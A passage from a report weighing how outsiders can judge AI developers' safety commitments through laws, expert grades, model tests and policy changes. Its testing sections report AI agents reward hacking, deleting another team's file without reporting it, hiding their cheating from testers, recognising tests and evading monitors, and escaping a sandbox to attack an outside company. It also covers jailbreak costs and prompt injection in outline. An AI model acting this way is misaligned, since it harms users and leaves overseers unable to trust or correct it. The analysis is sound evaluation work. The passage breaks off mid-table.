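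Companies that use one document for both purposes would face the opposite trade-off, since they could be fined for breaking any promise in it. A rater who compared such a document with Anthropic's voluntary policy would be comparing a legal text with a statement of aims. SB 53 also does not set a common format or level of detail. More than a year after the law passed, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

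### Verification after the first year

Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as "trust but verify". Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. They think the need for verification has become more urgent since the law passed, because models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They call SB 53 a critical first step, but say California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors to the paper have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

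So far the law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols. The enacted version does not require them. In September 2026, Newsom signed a law that lets the state certify independent organisations to review AI models, but Moses notes that developers don't have to hire one. Because hiring one is optional, observers could learn more from a developer's decision to do so than from a framework the law requires.

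That may change. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued the same month, asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification and on auditors embedded in the companies. On 18 November the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Compulsory audits would make hiring an auditor less of a signal, just as SB 53 made publishing a framework less of one, but readers could use the audit results to tell developers apart if they were made public.

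### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Developers can also face penalties for false safety claims under older laws that apply to any business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. It began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and has confirmed that it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC issued the subpoenas on 14 October, and each is more than 50 pages long. It requested marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The agency could therefore compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

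If the FTC penalised only companies whose safety claims were false, it would make it riskier for uncommitted developers to imitate committed ones, and would hardly affect the committed ones. This would apply to voluntary claims too, so Anthropic's separate policy might carry some legal risk after all. But an investigation is expensive for a company even before anything has been proved. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It has sent such demands to people at other companies, but Anthropic is the only company it has named as a target. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The company had also told prospective investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. If political hostility influences whom the agency investigates,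 an investigation is weak evidence about a company's honesty, and companies may respond by claiming less in public.

States are using similar powers. In mid-November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A month earlier, a group of state attorneys general had sued the company, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. No court had decided either case by early December.

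The FTC's inquiry and Bonta's suit both followed security incidents involving the companies' models, which suggests that developers are most likely to face legal trouble when something visibly goes wrong. A developer that quietly skips a promised evaluation and has no incident may never have to explain itself unless an employee reports it.

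## Grades from expert panels

Several groups collect evidence on all the leading companies, including those that have had no incident, and grade it. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which reached its fourth edition in July 2026.

In an earlier scorecard, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge scored companies on 42 practices that the British government had set out, and found that none met more than 82% of them. Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch, another earlier scorecard, in September 2025, but the institute still uses its record of the safety research that companies publish. The best framework scored only 34% on SaferAI's criteria, so scores depend heavily on how hard the test is. Comparing how raters rank the companies is safer than comparing their scores.

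### How the panel works

For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The panel included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who runs an advocacy group for AI regulation.

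The institute converts the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so safety frameworks, with four indicators, count as much as information sharing, with ten. A company that raised its framework grade from F to A would gain about two-thirds of a point overall.

The reviewers graded each company against fixed descriptions rather than ranking the companies against one another. For safety frameworks, an A requires a comprehensive framework with clear thresholds, safeguards and governance. A C is for a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance, a D for a weak and vague one, and an F means "no credible framework".

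### The scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) covered eight of the nine companies, using evidence up to November 2025. The ninth, Mistral, is a new addition.

| Company | Published a framework | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Framework grade, winter 2025 | Framework grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
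| OpenAI | Yes | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | No | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | No | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | No | not graded | F (0.33) | not graded | F |

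Letter grades can make changes in score look larger or smaller than they are, because the institute appears to round down. OpenAI lost 0.03 points and dropped from C+ to C because the boundary is at 2.3. An F covers every score from zero to just below 0.7.

The top three companies' scores barely changed. Only Meta's score rose, and the company moved from sixth place to fourth. xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point. Some of these changes may reflect the panel's membership, since two of the eight winter reviewers left and one new reviewer joined. The institute also added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, and gave the reviewers summaries of the new state laws for comparison. It told them not to grade against the laws, but reading them may still have raised the reviewers' expectations.

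Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition, so its score has hardly changed in a year. According to the United Nations University, Anthropic received a C in the first edition, in 2024, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a D+ and xAI a D-. The top three have therefore improved since then, but almost all of the improvement came before 2026.

### What a framework does for the grade

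Publishing a weak framework seems to raise a company's grade very little. xAI got a D for its framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- without one. By the grading descriptions, a company without a framework should get an F, but the Future of Life Institute says reviewers gave these two a little credit for their dedicated safety teams. It adds that companies without a framework could also gain a little from general commitments they had signed. DeepSeek still got an F, although it had signed the same Chinese commitments as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

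Because each letter covers a range, the underlying scores of xAI and Z.ai could differ by almost nothing or by as much as 0.6 points. Anthropic and xAI, which have both published frameworks, differ by 1.4 to 2.0 points. Grades can also move by one step when a company has published nothing new. Alibaba Cloud rose from F to D- without a framework. xAI fell from D+ to D, although the framework version in the summer grading sheets dates from August 2025, before the winter edition closed. The one-step difference between xAI and Z.ai is therefore no larger than the ordinary variation between editions.

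Publishing a framework still predicts the framework grade fairly well, since all five publishers scored above all four of the other companies, but it predicts other grades less well. In governance, three of the five publishers got a C- or better, and none of the other four did. In current harms, where reviewers looked at safety benchmarks and real incidents, three of the five publishers and two of the other four reached that level. Those two non-publishers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a C-, ahead of two publishers, Meta with a D- and xAI with an F. xAI also ranks below two companies without a framework in the overall score. The sample is only nine companies, but the grades suggest that having a framework reflects a company's paperwork more than its products.

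Among the companies that had published frameworks, governance accounted for much of the difference in grades. Reviewers praised Anthropic's framework for its definitions, thresholds and risk tiers, for naming an executive responsible for the policy, and for promising a third-party compliance review about once a year. They marked OpenAI down because its leaders can override its internal safety advisory group, and Google DeepMind because its framework leaves unclear who makes decisions and does not provide for an audit. Meta got credit for modelling threats but not for its coverage of chemical and biological risks. xAI's framework names no one with authority over deployment and no oversight body, so one reviewer called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

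Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, although the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in the same period. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel as a whole was evidently swayed more by the fuller text and the new outside reviews. That is a reasonable way to grade a document, but an observer trying to work out which companies would make large sacrifices for safety should probably give the pause commitment much more weight. The grade measures how well a company has described its risk management, which is only loosely related to whether the company is committed.

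### Discretion and secrecy

The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so that experts can emphasise whatever they consider most critical. It acknowledges that this makes the grades less consistent across reviewers and domains. One reviewer might grade a framework mainly on its thresholds and another mainly on who can stop a release. Readers can't tell what the average of those two grades measures.

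The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. Two reviewers who each gave a company a D- would produce the same result as one who gave an F and one who gave a C-, but the second result would reflect who happened to be on the panel rather than a consensus. Because not every reviewer grades every domain, one reviewer's departure could move a domain grade by a step or more. Confidentiality may make it easier for reviewers to fail a company they might later work with, but the institute could solve most of the problem by publishing the range of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

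Readers of SaferAI's ratings can look up the reasoning behind any score and see exactly where they disagree. The institute's report includes the evidence that reviewers saw and some of their comments, but readers cannot trace how a comment led to a grade.

The reviewers could judge only the available evidence, most of which came from the companies. The institute says this makes it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It left out some important subjects, such as how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough to compare. It also warns that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation either. Both are reasonable responses to missing evidence, but they lead to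 different grades.

The panel's own views may also help to explain the harsh grades for existential safety, where no company scored above a D+. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panellists share its concerns. These views do not obviously favour any company. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, was an early supporter of the institute, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but xAI still failed.

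Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because customers can then build in the safety controls they need. The objection is partly valid for the indicator on protecting safeguards from later modification, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model. It does not explain Mistral's F for safety frameworks. A company that releases its weights can still write down which capabilities would make it withhold a model, and the decision to release matters more for such a company because it cannot recall the weights.

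### Marks for answering the rater

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the institute itself. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other records whether the company's people endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which the institute describes as its own statement in its grading sheets. The institute says it included the second because an endorsement publicly commits a person or company to restraint, especially when it comes from the leadership.

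The direct effect on the scores is small. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, the difference between an A and an F on both indicators would be 0.8 points in that domain and 0.13 overall. That is enough to swap Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, but not to change the rank of any of the top four. Z.ai got a D for information sharing even though its chief executive signed the statement and the company answered the survey.

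A rater has a decent reason to record which companies answered, since those that decline to disclose usually have less to show, and naming them makes the refusal visible. There is no similarly good reason to record who signed the superintelligence statement, because signing reflects agreement with the institute's policy position more than safety practice. A developer could oppose a ban and still run its company carefully, or sign the statement and do nothing else.

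The survey probably matters more for the evidence it provides. It asked 34 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing policies, and reviewers used the answers throughout the grading sheets. Google DeepMind, for example, has not published its whistleblowing policy and shared the details only through the survey. The institute publishes the answers in full, which gives companies a reason not to lie, though few outsiders could catch a false answer about internal procedures.

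Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai answered the survey for both editions, while Meta answered only for the summer edition and xAI only for the winter one. This difference may have contributed a little to Meta's rise and xAI's fall, but stricter reviewers or real changes in conduct could explain most of the movement in grades. Two of xAI's largest drops came in governance and information sharing, the domains closest to the survey. But DeepSeek answered neither time and fell just as far in both domains, and Z.ai answered both times and also lost ground in them. Meta had also published a much fuller framework in April.

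### How far two raters agree

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI study described earlier, covers all five companies in the index that have a framework.

| Company | SaferAI's score | Panel's framework grade, winter 2025 | Panel's framework grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
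| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

The summer grades put the companies in the same order as SaferAI did, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. Two random rankings of five companies would agree at least this closely only about once in 24 tries, which suggests that the raters are responding to real differences between the documents.

But the raters are far from independent. The institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI, which also gave it the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings. The institute's reviewers did all of the grading, but they looked for the same things as SaferAI in the same kind of document, using some of the same evidence. As in the earlier example of two raters who read the same documents, the second verdict adds little. The agreement makes a reader more confident that Anthropic's framework is fuller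 than xAI's, but hardly more confident that Anthropic will follow it.

The raters also assessed different versions of the frameworks. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while the summer panel read version 3.2 along with the company's separate legal compliance framework. Meta and Google DeepMind had also revised their frameworks by then. The winter grades are closer in time to SaferAI's scores, but differ from them much more on Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scored the two companies one point apart out of 100, while the winter panel graded Google DeepMind a full letter above Meta.

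Stelling and colleagues say that other assessments favour Google DeepMind because they include things like safety research and reports on individual models. That explains AI Lab Watch's results and the index's overall scores. It explains the panel's framework grades less well, because those are supposed to cover only the frameworks. Perhaps the reviewers objected less than SaferAI did to Google DeepMind's discretionary wording, or perhaps the company's reputation for research influenced how they read its framework.

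The choice of material has made a large difference before. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in SaferAI's October 2024 ratings but fell behind Meta in July 2025. Meta had published its framework in between, but SaferAI had also stopped counting research papers and model reports. Google DeepMind objected that the new ratings did not take all of its safety efforts into account. The order of these two companies is therefore unsettled. The gap between the top two and xAI is more reliable because it appears under both methods.

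### Who uses the grades

The institute wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". This works only if people whose opinion a company cares about act on the grades, or the company expects them to. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. This is plausible for AI companies, which compete for a small number of researchers, but their study does not test it.

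The Future of Life Institute lists coverage of its index in The New York Times, the Financial Times, Reuters and many other outlets. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treated the summer grades as a matter of vendor governance and cautioned that they do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Buyers, recruits, investors and officials can therefore see the grades, but there is little evidence that any of these groups has changed a decision because of them.

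Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions and that more than half of the companies now take part, compared with almost none at first. He has an interest in believing this, and participation has stopped growing. Five companies answered in both of the last two editions, although the summer edition covered one more company. After the winter grades came out, Google DeepMind told reporters it would keep innovating on safety as its models improved, and xAI sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". The other six companies did not immediately comment.

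A better test is whether companies did what the Future of Life Institute recommended. In the winter edition, the institute advised Meta to complete the survey, and Meta did. It credited Anthropic with promising to publish a whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic has since published one for reporting breaches of its framework. However, California's new law requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns, which may be why Anthropic acted.

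The institute had less success with its more demanding advice. It told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their thresholds measurable, and repeated this in the summer. It asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws. OpenAI went on to endorse Illinois's law, but one of its co-founders helped to set up a political fund, now worth over $125 million, that opposes what it calls burdensome regulation. Meta still has not signed the EU code. The companies seem willing to answer questions and publish procedures for a better grade, which takes little effort. So far there is no clear case of a company accepting a stricter limit on its models because a panel had marked it down.

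## Safety tests of the models themselves

Panels depend heavily on what companies publish or tell them. Other raters avoid that problem by testing released models. Good results on these tests should be harder to imitate than a framework, because copied safeguards still have to work when someone attacks them. Three raters launched such public rankings between July and December 2026. They measure different things, and a developer that does well on one can do badly on another.

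### The cost of getting past a safeguard

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI research nonprofit FAR.AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 under identical conditions. It wanted to know how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable way past a model's safeguards. To count, a jailbreak had to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological or cyber attacks.

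FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the Anthropic and OpenAI models after several hundred thousand prompts. It estimates that finding one with its tools, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. It jailbroke each of the other two models for under $300. Grok 4.5 was the weakest, with an attack that worked in every field costing $58. By that estimate, the strongest models would cost at least 240 times as much to defeat as Grok 4.5.

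These prices are for a low-effort attacker. Skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, so it warns that passing does not certify a model as secure.

A failure is more informative. Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use, and it concludes that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". Google's failure to meet the standard supports this, since the company has plenty of money and engineers. But the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, and a company that started late might still be building its own. Failing therefore shows that a company gave this work too low a priority, but not that it is uncommitted.

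### Agents that cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, with 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. It tests how people could misuse a model, how well the safeguards hold up, and how AI agents behave while working for users. Gray Swan has results for 54 models on safeguards against chemical misuse, but for only 20 on cheating.

The cheating test measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

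OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. The Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The order among the leaders is uncertain, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the leaders and Grok 4.7 is far too wide to be due to chance.

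Even a low rate applies only to the tasks in the test. In July Britain's AI Security Institute gave five leading models a set of cyber tasks and caught all five cheating. Most did not admit it afterwards, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

For misuse, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made fifty would succeed at least once about half the time against Astra and 95% of the time against Neon. Gray Swan also found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

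The ranking changes again for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a failure rate of 94.3%.

Models from one company can also differ a lot. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, over three times the rate of Opus 5.5. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an observer's view of the company would depend heavily on which model they looked at, even though its leaders and framework were the same for both.

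### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

*Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced Artificial Analysis' Safety Index on 1 December. The index tests models on harmful and harmless requests of the same type, because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on many tests but be useless. The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. Four of the five tests are public. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, which checks whether common evasion methods can get past a model's refusals.

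The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context. This makes the scores easier to defend, but a high score shows only that a model handles the clearest cases well, and most developers, committed or not, have strong commercial reasons to get those right.

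Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include filters that run alongside the model. It runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines without such filters. This fairly reflects what an attacker faces, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes the general point in its title. But testing the two kinds of model differently makes companies harder to compare, because a low score for an open-weight model may reflect the decision to release the weights more than the care taken in training.

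### How the results compare with the panel's grades

Four developers appear both in FAR.AI's test and in the Future of Life Institute's summer index.

| Developer | Panel's overall grade, summer 2026 | FAR.AI's cost of a universal jailbreak | Gray Swan's cheating rate for one recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | none found, over $14,000 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C | none found, over $14,000 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
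| Google DeepMind | C | under $300 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| xAI | F | $58 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

FAR.AI's order is consistent with the panel's. With Anthropic and OpenAI tied at the top, that would happen by chance about one time in twelve, so it is modest evidence that both raters are responding to something real. It is stronger evidence than the agreement between the panel and SaferAI, because FAR.AI attacked products while SaferAI read documents. The panel also considered some safety benchmarks, though, so its grades are not based on documents alone.

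The sizes of the gaps differ much more than the order. The panel put Google DeepMind just behind OpenAI and far ahead of xAI, but in FAR.AI's test Google's model was much closer to xAI's. Other tests also produce a different order. The security vendor F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* place Grok 4.7 third, behind two Claude models, although Gray Swan found it to be among the worst models for cheating. Grok may have become harder to attack since version 4.5, or F5 Labs may use easier attacks. Resisting attacks and completing tasks honestly are also different abilities, so a model can have one without the other.

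Whether a company has published a framework is a poor predictor of these results. The best and worst models on Gray Swan's cheating test both come from companies with frameworks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai, which has no framework, among the worst performers, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did even worse, though their developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, have frameworks.

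### Present safeguards and future restraint

The raters can disagree without any being wrong, because they assess different things. A test result shows the skill and money a company has put into one product, while a framework is mainly about what the company will do later, when a more dangerous model is ready before its safeguards are.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, five months before FAR.AI reported that Claude Fable 5 had withstood every attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed the same test, and FAR.AI published that result eight days after OpenAI confirmed that its own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that the agents had escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test. FAR.AI tested whether outsiders could misuse a model, so its results don't show what a company's agents might do unprompted.

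Good safeguards also bring in customers, which weakens them as a signal. In the earlier example, full trust was worth 10 to a developer, and a demanding framework cost an uncommitted developer 12, so it did not publish one. Suppose strong safeguards cost it 12 too, but business customers would pay it 9 more for a secure product. The net cost is then 3, less than the 10 that trust is worth, so the uncommitted developer also builds strong safeguards. Passing the test would reveal little about a developer's motives, though the public would get a safer product.

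The panel can also consider conduct that no test of a model would detect. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that the reviewers ranked Anthropic first but criticised it for "questionable military engagements". Tests of released products also miss the models that companies keep for internal use, which SB 53 requires frameworks to cover. Testing those models requires the company's permission, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's way of granting it will produce meaningful oversight.

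### Preparing for a known test

Developers can train a model on a public test until it scores well without becoming safer in general. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added more private tests to its separate index of model capabilities "to prevent gaming". In the October version, which Artificial Analysis (2026) describes as the first built mostly on private datasets, 60% of the score came from private tests or held-out answers. Its Safety Index is more exposed to this kind of training because four of its five tests are public.

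Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It also collects new attacks through public competitions with thousands of participants, who don't know which model they are attacking. Developers can't easily prepare for attacks that have yet to be invented. In the latest competition, in November, the success rate of attempts ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

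FAR.AI has published its minimum standard, so developers know what to defend against. By holding some attacks back, it can check whether developers have defended against whole classes of attack or blocked only the ones in the standard. It plans to raise the standard as attacks improve.

A drawback of private tests is that readers have to trust the rater. Nobody outside Gray Swan can check whether its private scenarios are fair, whereas SaferAI's reasoning can be compared with the text of a framework by anyone who reads both.

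### Models that recognise tests

A more serious problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (a safety report published with the model) records increased signs that the model recognized it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026).

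GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's test. A model that cheated in 20% of real tasks, but never when it recognised a test, would score 0.8%, the same as Astra, if it recognised 96% of tests. There is no evidence that this happened, and Astra may simply cheat less, but the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. This problem is likely to get worse as models get better at recognising tests.

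It would help to know why a model behaved well, but this is hard to establish. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts the example of an AI agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. It looked competent until someone moved the coin. Similarly, a model that behaves well because it expects a test could pass every test and still fail in use.

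Testing conditions can also mislead in simpler ways. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a meeting it held in July, mentions evaluations that give models a fraction of the computing power they have in real use, and benchmarks on which models have overtaken the expert graders. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) adds that models increasingly cheat on tests. Cheating can make a model seem to have reached a framework's capability threshold when it has not.

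A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This affects ratings of models more than ratings of the companies' frameworks, because a framework's text is the same for every reader. A rater can reduce the problem by making tests more like ordinary work or by studying records of real use, but only the developers hold most of those records.

### Testers and their customers

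Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its Safety Index with Nvidia and Microsoft, and its supporting partners include Gray Swan and the developers Naver and Inflection. Two of the three raters therefore work with each other and with Nvidia, whose models they rank.

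There is no evidence that these ties have changed a result. Gray Swan ranked Nvidia's model last in its November competition and reported the model's poor result on prompt injection. The ties could still have a subtler influence, for example on which risks a rater decides to measure. Artificial Analysis says its partners identified the harms of most concern.

Rules on independence may not catch such ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) notes that the standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, has a checklist that covers staff who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. METR recently assessed Anthropic while one of its evaluators was in talks with the company about a job, and still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Scientific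 journals usually ask about earlier years too, and *PNAS*, for example, goes back 48 months.

Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot deal with a tester's hope of being invited back. This matters most for evaluators who need a developer's cooperation, and less for a rater that can test any model on the market. FAR.AI has helped developers improve their safeguards, so it too has relationships to protect, yet it published failing results for Google DeepMind and xAI. Publishing such results is better evidence of a rater's independence than a conflict-of-interest policy could be.

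## Commitments beyond a framework and how rivals responded

Developers with similar documents and test results can still try to stand apart by promising or doing something their rivals have not. In the signalling models, such a step breaks up a pool if an uncommitted developer would lose by copying it, because the audience can then conclude, by the intuitive criterion, that whoever took it is committed. We can roughly check this against which steps rivals have copied since 2023 and how quickly. Most of the clear cases began with Anthropic, so they are better evidence of how rivals respond to one company than of how developers behave in general.

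### The first framework

Anthropic published its safety framework on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed after about three months, Google DeepMind after eight and Meta after almost 17. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI.

At first the framework required little of Anthropic beyond staff time. It required more in May 2025, when the company decided it could no longer make a good case that its models gave novices little help with biological weapons. Anthropic then activated stricter safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included programs that screen requests for dangerous content. Holden Karnofsky, who led a later rewrite of the framework, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without a framework very much like this one. Many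 departments had to cooperate, and a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Karnofsky works for Anthropic, but his account is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for the company's model. FAR.AI also found none for OpenAI's model, and SaferAI scored OpenAI's framework only one point below Anthropic's. Being first therefore no longer sets Anthropic apart from OpenAI on either measure, though both are well ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI.

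### The promise to pause and its exceptions

The strictest part of the original framework was the promise to stop training and deploying more dangerous models if their safeguards were not ready. Even version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that, from the second version, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the framework's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

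The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), read alongside the commentary, gives this history:

| Version | Date | Main change for an outside observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals with weaker safeguards, and no fixed list of tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
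| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard, leaving out sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause, but new Risk Reports, roadmaps and competitor-contingent clauses |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Statement that the company may consider pausing in other cases too |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews |
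| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower reading of the threshold for automated AI research |

Version 2.2 relaxed the security standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it. Anthropic explained that the biological threat came mostly from large numbers of people using a jailbroken model, and that theft by an insider would hardly affect that threat. This may well be right, but an outsider who sees a company relax a standard just before applying it cannot easily tell whether it did so for a good reason or for convenience.

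Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so the promise to pause was not put to its main test in the 29 months it lasted.

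Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its ASL-3 safeguards or better. The old policy also required security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model at higher thresholds, but this is now only a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, but now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or far behind.

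### The competitor-contingent clauses

An appendix sets out when rivals' conduct would bind Anthropic to do more. In version 3.4 it covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it would delay a model |
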